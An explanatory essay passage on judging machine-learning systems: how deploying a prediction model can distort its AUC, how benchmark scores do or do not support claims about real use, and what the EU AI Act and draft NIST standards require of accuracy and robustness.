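In one example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to keep it for those likely to live longest. A model predicts survival from how fast a tumor is growing, and the hospital stops treating patients with fast-growing tumors because they are predicted to die sooner. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients the radiotherapy was helping.

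Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing ones. With treatment, 60 patients in the slow-growing group and 40 in the fast-growing group survive for six months. Without treatment, only 20 in the fast-growing group survive that long.

| | Everyone treated | Only the slow group treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors in the slow group | 60 | 60 |
| Survivors in the fast group | 40 | 20 |
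| Overall survival | 50% | 40% |
| Share of survivors predicted to do better | 60/100 = 60% | 60/80 = 75% |
| Share of deaths predicted to do worse | 60/100 = 60% | 80/120 = 67% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model gives only two different predictions, so its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity for survival, the two shares above it. Withdrawing treatment killed 20 patients whom the model had already ranked lower, which made the groups easier to tell apart. Plain accuracy would also have risen, from 60% to 70%.

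The theorem covers any two groups of this kind. If a hospital treats only the group with the better predicted outcome, and the treatment never makes that outcome less likely in either group, the AUC cannot fall. This holds however accurate the model was before the hospital adopted it. The new policy harms patients if it withdraws a treatment that was helping them or introduces one that hurts them. For a treatment that helps both groups, there are four possibilities:

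| Who gets treatment now | Everyone got it before | No one got it before |
|---|---|---|
| Only the group with the better outlook | AUC rises, patients do worse | AUC rises, patients do better |
| Only the group with the worse outlook | AUC falls, patients do worse | AUC falls, patients do better |

Whether the AUC rises or falls after a change in treatment depends on which group gets the treatment, not on whether the change helped. A hospital that relied on the AUC could therefore abandon a good model. Suppose 30 of 100 high-risk patients and 10 of 100 low-risk patients would have a heart attack, and the hospital starts giving the high-risk group a drug that halves their risk. Heart attacks fall from 40 to 25, but the AUC drops from 0.66 to 0.56 because the two groups' risks are now closer together.

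The proof assumes that the model sorts patients into two groups, that the treatment and the outcome are both yes-or-no, and that neither outcome is certain in either group. It also assumes that the hospital treated everyone or no one before it adopted the model, that it now treats only one group, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Real models use many facts about patients whose treatment already varied, and van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to future work. Within the simple setting, the problem does not require unusual numbers. In their simulations, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, and this could happen even when the treatment worked about equally well in both groups.

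They also prove that a model whose predictions match the outcomes in both groups before the hospital adopts it will remain calibrated afterwards only if, in each group, either the treatment stays the same or the change makes no difference to the outcome. In the tumor example, the model correctly predicted 40% survival for the fast group when everyone got treatment. Using the model changed who got treatment, and 20% of that group survive under the new policy, so the prediction is no longer correct.

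Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after adoption is not useful for treatment decisions. That is too strong if a treatment has harms that the predicted outcome leaves out. If radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumors, the hospital could use the model to stop giving it to patients who have them. Survival would stay at 60% and the model would remain calibrated, but the patients would be spared the side effects, as the hospital intended.

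These results make it harder to interpret a fall in accuracy after a system goes into use. An early study of DEWS estimated its AUC at 0.86, and Perdomo and colleagues later measured 0.80. The model may have been less accurate on new students. But the AUC would also fall if help for high-risk students worked, because more of them would graduate despite the prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise the same possibility for Epic's first sepsis model, although a better-supported explanation there is that Epic and the Michigan team defined sepsis differently.

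Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend separating these explanations by randomly giving some doctors access to a model and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts the model is easier, but other treatments and policies may have changed in the meantime. In the tumor example, a large enough randomized trial would show about 50% survival among patients whose doctors lacked the model and 40% among those whose doctors had it.

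## When does a score justify the claim that a system serves its purpose?

A trial like MASAI takes years, and people usually have to choose a system before anyone has run one. They have test scores and a claim about what the scores mean, such as "this model scores 90% on medical exam questions, so it can advise patients". Psychologists have long faced this problem, because they use tests to draw conclusions about things they can't measure directly, such as intelligence or suitability for a job. Shepard (2016) describes a century of disagreement among them about what makes such a conclusion valid, but also substantial progress.

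### What can be valid

Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, describes a traditional account with three kinds of validity:

- Content validity is the degree to which the test items cover the subject. A test for giving medical advice would lack it if no question asked when to call an ambulance.
- Criterion validity is the degree to which scores agree with an outcome or an accepted standard outside the test. If the outcome comes later, psychologists call this predictive validity. The exam would have it if models with higher scores went on to give patients better advice.
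- Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property that its makers say it measures. It matters most for properties that nobody can observe directly, such as medical reasoning. A model that had memorized typical exam questions could score well without much of it.

Messick considered this list fragmented and incomplete, partly because it ignores the social consequences of using a score.

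In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) focused on the argument that leads from a score to a conclusion. On this view, validity belongs to an interpretation or use of a score, not to the test itself. For example, a medical student who scores 90% on an exam has usually also spent years examining patients under supervision, so the examiners can assume many skills that the exam doesn't test. Nobody can assume that a language model has those skills, so the same score on the same questions can support a conclusion about the student but not about the model.

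The idea is older than Kane's paper. Cronbach and Meehl wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Borsboom and colleagues disagree, treating validity as a property of the test itself, which is valid if the thing being measured causes the scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka think the two accounts are compatible, because one defines validity and the other describes how to establish it. Lissitz and Samuelsen care more about usefulness. By that standard, if exam scores reliably predicted the quality of a model's advice, a hospital could use them without settling what they measure.

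### From an exam score to a patient

Freiesleben and Zezulka adapted Kane's approach to AI benchmarks by splitting the path from score to decision into steps, each with its own conditions. For the medical claim, the steps look like this:

| From | To | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on these questions | About 90% on new questions of the same kind | The model has not seen the questions. They are independent draws from one population. There are enough of them. |
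| New questions of the same kind | Other tests of medical knowledge | Results hold up with other sources, countries and question formats. Other ways of scoring point to the same conclusion. |
| Tests of medical knowledge | The task of advising patients | The test poses the problem that patients pose. Its cases represent the people who will ask. The metric reflects what makes advice good. |
| Skill at advising patients | A decision to let the model do it | The rule for using the model reflects benefits and harms. It is fair to different groups. It has no bad effects on the wider health system. |

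The first step may be well supported. With 1,000 independent questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, provided the model hasn't seen the questions before. The second step is less certain because exams often provide a list of possible answers, which is missing when a patient describes symptoms.

The claim fails at the third step. An exam question gives all the relevant facts, while patients leave some out and may not know which ones matter. In the volunteer experiment described in the previous section, people using the chatbots named a relevant condition far less often than the chatbots did alone. The metric is also wrong for the task, because an exam gives the same credit for recognizing a stroke as for recalling the name of an enzyme.

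A model that advised well might still fail the fourth step. If it sent every worried caller to the emergency department, each caller might be a little safer, but the department would have less time for seriously ill people.

Kane compares such a chain to a bridge with several spans, which is unusable if one of them has collapsed. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that researchers should work on the weakest step first. A larger exam would reduce the margin of error in the first step but would not strengthen the third. Small doubts also add up. If each of the four steps has an independent 90% chance of being sound, the chance that all four are sound is only about 66%.

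### The critics

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji and colleagues objected to tests presented as measures of general ability. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's summary of the argument, a benchmark can faithfully represent only a well-specified task. Someone can list what "read a handwritten digit" involves and check whether a test covers it, but no one can do this for "understand language", so no one can tell whether a given set of questions represents it.

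Freiesleben and Zezulka take the objection seriously but still see a role for tests of broad capabilities. People use language models for far more tasks than anyone could test separately, so a score informative about many of them would be valuable. It would need a theory of how the capability relates to the tasks. Psychologists have worked on theories of human abilities for decades and still find this hard. It is also unclear how far those theories apply to language models.

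The broadest evidence on current practice comes from a review of 445 language-model benchmarks published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts record how each benchmark defined its subject, chose its questions and reported its results. (Bean also led the experiment with volunteers.)

About 22% of the benchmarks did not define what they were testing, and 47.8% of the rest used a contested definition, as often happens with ideas like "harmlessness". About 59% of all the benchmarks therefore lacked an agreed definition. In 12.3%, all the questions came from convenience sampling, which means using whatever data is easy to get. Another 27.0% used it for some of their questions, though the paper's recommendations give 27.0% as the total for both groups. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical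 tests to compare results, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Just over half (53.4%) offered some evidence that they measured what they were supposed to.

One of the review's examples shows how convenience sampling can mislead. AIME is a mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators, so its question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with. A benchmark that reuses AIME questions therefore barely tests how well a model handles awkward numbers, and readers can't tell this from the score.

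The review counts what researchers reported, not whether their tests work. A benchmark may rank models correctly even without error bars, and one with a careful definition may have bad questions. The experts' judgments were also only moderately consistent. When two of them reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The review did not cover tests that companies released without peer review, some of which are widely used.

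Branford and Kraft (2026) cite the review in *The Benchmark Trap* but conclude, much more harshly, that the systematic lack of construct validity, or of evidence for it, makes many benchmarks "largely useless" and misleading. If a test lacks construct validity, its score is a poor guide to the property in its name, but if it lacks only the evidence, its validity is unknown and should be checked. The review supports the second description. Bean and colleagues themselves judge GSM8K, the school mathematics test, to be generally valid for school mathematics, while doubting that it supports claims about logical reasoning in general.

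Branford and Kraft are more convincing about incentives. A high score brings a company customers and prestige, so the company has a reason to make its score look good. They cite an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Meta's team had used different models for different benchmarks when reporting results for its Llama 4 family. A reader who combined those scores would be describing a model that didn't exist, and better benchmark questions wouldn't have prevented that mistake.

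### What a ranking can show

Moritz Hardt accepts nearly all of these criticisms, and Quanta Magazine describes him as thinking that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. In his book *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Princeton University Press, 2026), he looks for the scientific reasons why benchmarks have worked despite their flaws. In an essay about the book for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that the main thing science gets from benchmarks is model rankings, because rankings, unlike absolute scores, carry over from one dataset to another.

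Every model's accuracy fell on the rebuilt ImageNet test, but the order hardly changed. The leading designs of the ImageNet era kept their order even when trained from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web pictures designed to be as different from ImageNet as possible except in size. A plausible reason is that an absolute score depends heavily on how hard the items are, and harder items lower every model's score without necessarily changing which model is ahead.

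The designs ranked in the same order on ImageNot when each was trained from scratch. A hospital buys one trained model, so this result is less useful to it.

A model can also come first and still be far from good enough, as the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 shows. In the challenge, 160 teams used surveys of more than 4,200 American families to try to predict children's circumstances at age 15. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average, the best scores were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for layoffs. A school that relied on the best forecast of grades would often have been badly wrong. The ranking was also unreliable. When researchers resampled the test data, a different model came first for grades more than half the time.

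Hardt also says that rankings have become less reliable with language models. Developers train these on huge collections of web text, so one model may have seen much more material resembling the test than another. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that existing benchmarks rank language models in contradictory ways, even when the benchmarks are meant to test similar skills. They propose giving every model the same training for each benchmark before testing it. This compares the models' potential more fairly, but a clinic that uses a model as supplied by its developer wants to know how it performs without the extra training.

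Combining many tests into one ranking also creates a problem, because adding a weaker model can change which model leads. Suppose model A beats model B on three tasks out of five, and the leaderboard orders models by their average place. A leads with 1.4 to B's 1.6. Then model C, which is worse than both overall, joins. It comes last on the three tasks that A wins, but finishes between B and A on the other two. A's average place becomes 1.8 and B's stays at 1.6, so B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. Hardt traces this to voting theory, in which no method of combining rankings is free of such problems, and says that more varied collections of tasks are more sensitive to irrelevant changes.

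Systems are also hard to rank when their scores are nearly the same. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks in which 29 showed high or very high saturation, meaning that the top models' scores were close together.

In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo thinks the two camps are mostly arguing about different uses of the same number. Developers use a benchmark as a compass, to see whether a change has improved their model. Buyers and regulators want a certificate that a system is good enough to use. Hardy and colleagues interviewed practitioners and found that those in every setting used benchmarks to compare models. Academics found benchmarks suitable for tracking research progress, while people in product and policy work often found them inadequate for substantial decisions.

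A developer who follows a misleading score wastes some training time. If a regulator approves an unsafe system because of one, the harm falls on people who had no say in the test. It therefore makes sense to demand stronger evidence for approving a system than for guiding its development, even if the score is identical. Koyejo adds that a score can also fail as a guide to development, for instance when developers train their models specifically for the test.

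### The case for small claims

In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) start with the claim and examine how far it goes beyond what was measured. They distinguish claims about things that can be measured directly, such as accuracy on textbook algebra problems, from claims about abstract properties, such as mathematical reasoning. The best evidence is a direct measurement of what the claim is about, under the conditions in which it matters. The next best is proof that the score predicts it. An argument that relies on an abstract property is a last resort, because it requires knowing how that property relates to other properties and to observable results. Nobody has worked out these relationships for AI systems.

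They apply this to GPQA, a science test. A high score reasonably supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, because experts wrote and checked the questions, though the test may cover some fields too thinly. To claim that the model would also do well on a PhD qualifying exam, someone would have to show that GPQA scores correlate with results on such exams. A claim about general reasoning would need still more evidence, including evidence that the test doesn't mainly reward knowledge or memory.

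The medical claim is even harder to justify. Arguing from a GPQA score to accurate diagnosis requires showing that the score reflects scientific reasoning, that this extends to medical reasoning, and that medical reasoning leads to accurate diagnoses in practice. Using medical exam questions shortens the argument, but the step from medical reasoning to actual diagnoses still needs support.

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that an imperfect test can still support a narrow claim. A mathematics score that fails to measure reasoning, for example, can still support a claim about mathematics problems. This is a useful correction to the critics, but people can easily read a narrow claim as a broader one. A company can state only that its model scored 90% on an exam and let customers assume it has abilities the exam didn't test.

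For some narrow purposes, a score provides most of the evidence needed to show that a system serves them. If a post office wants a program to read handwritten postcodes, it can test the program on a random sample of its own envelopes, photographed by its own machines. The labels are easy to check, the program works without human help, and a misread code does about the same harm wherever it occurs. The post office would still need to know how much harm a misdirected letter does and how well its current method performs, but it would have little reason to ask whether the program "understands" handwriting.

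### Do tests with the same name measure the same thing?

Developers often group their scores under broad headings such as reasoning, knowledge or bias. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues tested these groupings against two criteria from the study of construct validity. Tests of the same property should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree less with tests of other properties (discriminant validity).

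The researchers ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 17 covering four kinds of capability and 39 covering seven safety concepts, such as refusing harmful requests. They dropped eight benchmarks because the top models scored barely higher than the middle ones or because answer-formatting problems had distorted the results. For every pair of the remaining 48, they calculated the rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two benchmarks rank the models.

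Capability benchmarks in the same category consistently agreed with each other, but safety benchmarks often didn't. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many correlations between benchmarks in the same category were close to zero or negative, so a model that looks safe on one test may look unsafe on another in that category.

A second analysis used the models' answers to individual questions. For each pair of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues hid a fifth of the answers and predicted them twice, first with a single ability per model for both benchmarks and then with a separate ability for each. If separate abilities make the predictions much better, the benchmarks probably measure different things. The table shows how much separate abilities improved the AUC, in percentage points.

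| Pair of benchmarks | Improvement from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.2 |
| Two reasoning tests | 1.6 |
| A knowledge test and a reasoning test | 1.1 |
| Two capability tests with the same heading | 1.2 |
| Two safety tests with the same heading | 3.2 |
| A refusal test and an over-refusal test | 6.2 |

A knowledge test and a reasoning test had at least as much in common as two reasoning tests did, so the headings "knowledge" and "reasoning" may not stand for separate abilities. Refusal tests reward excessive caution, so researchers created other tests for over-refusal, which means turning down harmless requests. The two kinds of test should give different results, and the last row shows that they do, which is some reason to trust the method.

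How closely two tests' results correlated sometimes depended more on how the tests were scored than on their subject. When Desai and colleagues used both shared heading and shared format to explain the correlations, format had about twice the weight (0.275 against 0.138). Results were especially similar among tests in which another language model judged free-form answers. Among bias tests, one test's results for race and gender were more alike than two different tests' results for gender.

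They also found individual tests that seem to be in the wrong category. For example, a question in BBQ, a bias test, might say that Maria and John often go to the gym together and ask who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with their scores on reasoning tests than with their scores on other bias tests, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In recent releases of commercial models, developers often reported this accuracy as their only bias result. A hospital that wants a chatbot to treat all patients alike could learn from it mainly how well the chatbot reasons.

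That comparison has a weakness, because the other bias tests agree so little with one another that a test can easily correlate more strongly with something else. Desai and colleagues also chose many of the headings themselves, since benchmark papers are often vague about what they measure. They point out that low agreement isn't necessarily a fault, because safety may have several parts, and a model can be good at one and bad at another.

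The finding about knowledge and reasoning needs more caution because the open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Larger models may be better at both, even though two models of similar size could differ a great deal in one of them. Shoe size and vocabulary likewise increase together among children aged 4 to 16, though they are separate traits. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, but their results held up separately for models released before and after October 2024.

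All 56 benchmarks consist of single exchanges that a program can score, so the study doesn't show how tests of agents or long conversations would compare. It also compares tests only with one another, and two tests that agreed perfectly could both be bad at predicting whether patients get good advice.

### Nothing, something or enough?

Someone might go further than Branford and Kraft and hold that scores say nothing about use. Low scores are the simplest counterexample. A model that gets most medical exam questions wrong is very unlikely to be a good adviser, because good advice requires much of the same knowledge. The poor results of the Fragile Families Challenge likewise led Freiesleben and Zezulka to conclude that predictions of this kind, made from the data usually available, will very likely be weak, especially for young and marginalized people. That is a conclusion about use, and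 a government planning to base policy on such forecasts should take it seriously. (They don't accept the larger claim that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable.)

The hospital and school cases in the previous section show that a high score is not enough to establish that a system serves its purpose. Epic's first sepsis model and Wisconsin's dropout forecasts both had respectable AUCs, yet the sepsis model missed most sepsis cases in Michigan, and nobody could show that the forecasts helped students.

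Between these positions, the value of a score depends on how often unsuitable systems achieve it too. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{suitable}\mid\text{high score})}{P(\text{unsuitable}\mid\text{high score})} = \frac{P(\text{suitable})}{P(\text{unsuitable})} \times \frac{P(\text{high score}\mid\text{suitable})}{P(\text{high score}\mid\text{unsuitable})}.$$

Suppose 20% of the available models would advise patients well. Of those good advisers, 95% score at least 90% on the exam, but so do 60% of the models that would advise badly. A score of at least 90% then raises the chance that a model is suitable from 20% to only 28%, so it is weak evidence that the model would advise well. A lower score is a good reason to rule a model out, because it reduces that chance to 3%.

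If only 5% of the unsuitable models got a high score, the same result would raise the chance to 83%. The exam alone can't show which situation is real. To find out, researchers have to test the exam's predictive validity by measuring how well the advice of a range of models serves patients and comparing the results with the models' exam scores. The experiment with volunteers began this work with three chatbots, whose exam scores poorly predicted how well their users would do.

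The last step in Kane's approach is to narrow the claim until the evidence supports it. If the model that scored 90% had not seen the questions before, a defensible claim would be that it can correctly answer about nine in ten exam questions of this kind and knows enough medicine to be worth trying out with patients under a doctor's supervision.

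## What do law and official standards require a score to show?

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider, meaning the company or public body that develops an AI system and puts it on the market, largely decides how much evidence is enough before the system can be sold. The Act's rules on accuracy and robustness apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes some uses in education, law enforcement and public services. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under a safety law listed in Annex I. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect melanoma detectors to come under Annex I as medical devices.

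### An appropriate level

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. It sets no minimum score and names no metric. Providers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. The European Commission must work with metrology authorities, which maintain measurement standards, and similar bodies to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not tell whether anyone was developing such benchmarks.

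The appropriate level of accuracy and robustness depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. Under Recital 74 of the EU AI Act, everything the provider says about the system, including in its advertising, determines that purpose. Suppose a company's instructions limit a melanoma detector to patients referred by a doctor, but its advertisements show holidaymakers checking their freckles. The company would struggle to argue that a score from referred patients was enough.

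The Act also uses "accuracy" in a wider sense than machine-learning researchers do. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asks the standards organizations CEN and CENELEC to write technical standards for the Act. The request defines accuracy as the "capability of the AI system to perform the task" for which it was designed. It warns against confusing this with "statistical accuracy", which it calls one of several possible metrics. A program that always answers "no melanoma" can have high statistical accuracy but cannot find melanomas.

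How strict this definition is depends on how the provider describes the task. The US program that chose patients for extra care would be accurate if its task was to forecast costs, but much less accurate if it was to find people with complex health needs. The Act's emphasis on intended purpose favors the second description, because hospitals bought the program to choose patients. Even so, a sepsis alarm could perform its task well without saving anyone, if doctors had already begun treatment before it sounded.

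### Robustness without the attackers

Researchers usually treat resistance to blur and resistance to attack as two kinds of robustness, but Article 15 puts them in separate paragraphs under different names.

| Problem | Usual research term | Term in Article 15 |
|---|---|---|
| A cheap camera blurs the picture | Natural robustness | Robustness |
| A tool or a connection fails | Fault robustness | Robustness |
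| A system that keeps learning is trained on its own biased outputs | Feedback loop | Robustness |
| An attacker alters the pixels | Adversarial robustness | Cybersecurity |
| An attacker plants false training data | Data poisoning | Cybersecurity |

A RobustBench score is therefore evidence about cybersecurity in the Act's terms, while an ImageNet-C score is evidence about robustness. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) wrote *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* to help connect the legal terms with those used in research. Some cases are still hard to classify. For example, the cybersecurity paragraph concerns "unauthorised third parties", but a customer who persuades a chatbot to break its rules is usually an authorized user.

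Both paragraphs also cover more than a model's answers. A provider may achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, so a system that sends blurred pictures to a dermatologist could be legally robust even if its model classifies them badly. Cybersecurity measures include detecting and responding to attacks. Keeping strangers away from a clinic's camera might protect patients better than raising the model's robust accuracy by ten points.

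The wording on robustness is stricter than "appropriate", since systems must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults. That can hardly mean maximizing the robustness score regardless of other effects, because some methods of raising it make a model less accurate on ordinary inputs.

### Who decides, and who checks

The Act leaves the provider to make the four choices that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify, from the metric to the pass mark, but requires the provider to explain some of them. In the technical documentation, the provider must list the metrics, justify them for the system in question, and give the system's expected accuracy both overall and for the specific groups of people on whom the provider intends the system to be used. The group figures are valuable because an overall figure can hide poor results for one group.

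In most cases the provider also checks its own system. Some systems need an assessment by a notified body, an organization approved by a national authority. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may currently need one, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The provider of a program that marks school exams can therefore choose the metric, the test data and the pass mark, and declare that the program passed. National market surveillance authorities can investigate afterwards and impose fines. The organizations that use the system have to monitor its performance.

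Products under Annex I more often get an outside assessment, but some product-safety laws let a manufacturer rely on official standards instead. The European Parliament and Council made clear that adding a high-risk AI system to the product doesn't remove this option.

### Later dates

Papers written before July 2026 usually say that these rules apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for products. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems under Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I. Its two main stated reasons are that the standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

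Some systems may be exempt from Article 15 for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules apply, it may generally keep selling that model without meeting them, provided the design doesn't change significantly. A melanoma detector that reached the market in July 2028 could therefore be exempt while a better one that arrived in September had to comply. The Commission may also limit parts of Article 15 for products covered by safety laws that protect people at least as well, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those limits.

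### The missing standards

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that CEN or CENELEC writes at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the EU's Official Journal. Companies don't have to follow it, but if they do, authorities presume they meet the legal requirements it covers. A standard on accuracy could therefore settle much of what "appropriate" means in practice.

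The EU AI Act does not yet have a harmonised standard for accuracy or robustness scores. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards organizations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 the Act had one harmonised standard, EN 18286. It took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. As its title suggests, the standard covers how a provider organizes its work. A company that follows it in full still has no official guidance on whether, for example, 90% sensitivity is enough.

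The planned standards have been renumbered, which makes older papers confusing. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expected a single standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2 ("pr" marks a draft). A robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, also uses that number. But Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, lists prEN 18229-2 as a standard on transparency. Accuracy is now Part 4 of the series, and DIN, the German standards institute, opened its project on it only on 4 August 2026, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework*. DIN lists the same starting date for Part 5, on robustness. A separate draft, prEN 18282, covers attacks such as adversarial examples and data poisoning, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*.

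The accuracy standard will probably not set minimum scores. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues had predicted that the standard would not set minimum scores. European standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value, and scientists don't agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses. The standard will probably tell providers how to choose, measure and document a metric, but let them decide how high the score must be.

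The Commission's request would allow more than that. It calls for metrics and "suitably defined levels" for certain kinds of system where justified. Where a standard can't address each purpose separately, it must at least offer a range of technical options for providers to choose from.

### The American drafts

The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, lists "valid and reliable" first among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. A valid system is one shown to serve a specific intended use. A reliable system performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Accuracy and robustness both contribute to validity and reliability, so the framework, like the AI Act, treats a score as evidence about a specific use. Unlike the Act, the framework is voluntary, so it does not legally require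 anyone to produce that evidence.

NIST has since drafted more detailed advice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft from January 2026 on testing language models and agents with automated benchmarks. It groups its practices into three stages:

1. Define what the evaluation is for, and select benchmarks to match.
2. Set up the tests and run them.
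3. Analyze the results and report them.

A hospital that followed this order would have to say what it wanted to know about a chatbot before looking at its exam scores. AI 800-3 helps with the third stage by separating benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. NIST acknowledges that automated benchmarks can't meet every objective of an evaluation, and recommends them particularly to organizations short of time, expertise or money.

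A second draft, NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), describes a four-stage method for designing an assessment around an organization's own goals. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. As in a decathlon, a system goes through several events, and each produces data on something the organization wants to measure. For a medical chatbot, one event could be an exam and another an experiment with volunteers. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026.

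Together the two drafts cover much of what connects a score to its consequences, which the AI Act's standards don't yet do. But companies may ignore the drafts, and whoever runs the test sets the passing score.

### Should the law set a number?

One argument for fixed thresholds is that a company that chooses its own metric and pass mark, and then assesses itself, will be tempted to choose ones its system can meet. Even an honest company can't know whether an authority will later accept its choice. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) argues that generic standards on robustness leave providers too much to interpret and invite arbitrary decisions. With a published number, everyone would know the requirement in advance, and an inspector could check it.

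The trouble is that a number suited to one use can be harmful in another. Tamponi and colleagues compare a filter that selects safe videos for children with a program that detects shoplifters. The filter should rarely let a harmful video through, even if it also blocks many good ones. A shop may prefer to catch most thieves and put up with false alerts. Suppose 1,000 videos include 900 that are safe for children, and two filters give these results:

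| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Videos approved | 600 | 900 |
| Harmful videos among them | 3 | 45 |
| Precision | 99.5% | 95% |
| Recall | 66% | 95% |

A law that required every system to reach 90% recall would ban filter A and allow filter B, which lets children see fifteen times as many harmful videos.

Thresholds for resistance to attack would also go out of date. The k-Winners-Take-All defense had a robust accuracy of 52.4% until stronger attacks reduced it to 7.4%, so it would at first have met a legal minimum of 50% without being secure. Lawmakers could specify the attack as well as the score, but developers would then have a reason to defend against that attack and neglect others.

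These objections are much weaker against separate numbers for separate uses than against one number for all systems. Recital 74 mentions EU law on weighing and measuring instruments, which sets maximum errors for each kind of instrument. Such limits work partly because people agree on what a kilogram is and an inspector can carry a reference weight into any shop. Reading postcodes comes close to meeting these conditions, but detecting melanoma does not, because the labels are less certain, patients differ between clinics, and the harm of an error depends on what the clinic does next.

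Tamponi and colleagues propose several layers of standards. General standards would define terms and principles, while others would identify the risks in each field and guide the choice of tests. A shared collection of methods and benchmarks, open to new proposals from providers, would keep the system current. The collection would address the complaint about outdated numbers better than the one about self-interest, since providers could propose tests that favor them. Someone independent would have to decide which proposals to accept.

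If standards include pass marks, the people who write them will decide how many missed cancers are acceptable, so it matters who they are. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, has handled a complaint from someone who sought documents on the affiliations of experts involved in the AI standards. In November 2026 the Ombudsman called for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

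One requirement could apply to most yes-or-no systems without setting a minimum score. A provider would declare how many false alarms it considers as bad as one miss, then show that its system does better than flagging everybody or flagging nobody. If each miss counts as 100 false alarms, the imaginary melanoma detector would pass in the group with 20 ill people. Its errors there add up to the equivalent of 699 false alarms, compared with 2,000 for flagging nobody and 9,980 for flagging everybody. The always-"no" program could not pass whatever number the provider declared, because it flags nobody and so cannot do better than flagging nobody. Doctors could still object that 100 was the wrong number, but they would know which number the provider had used.
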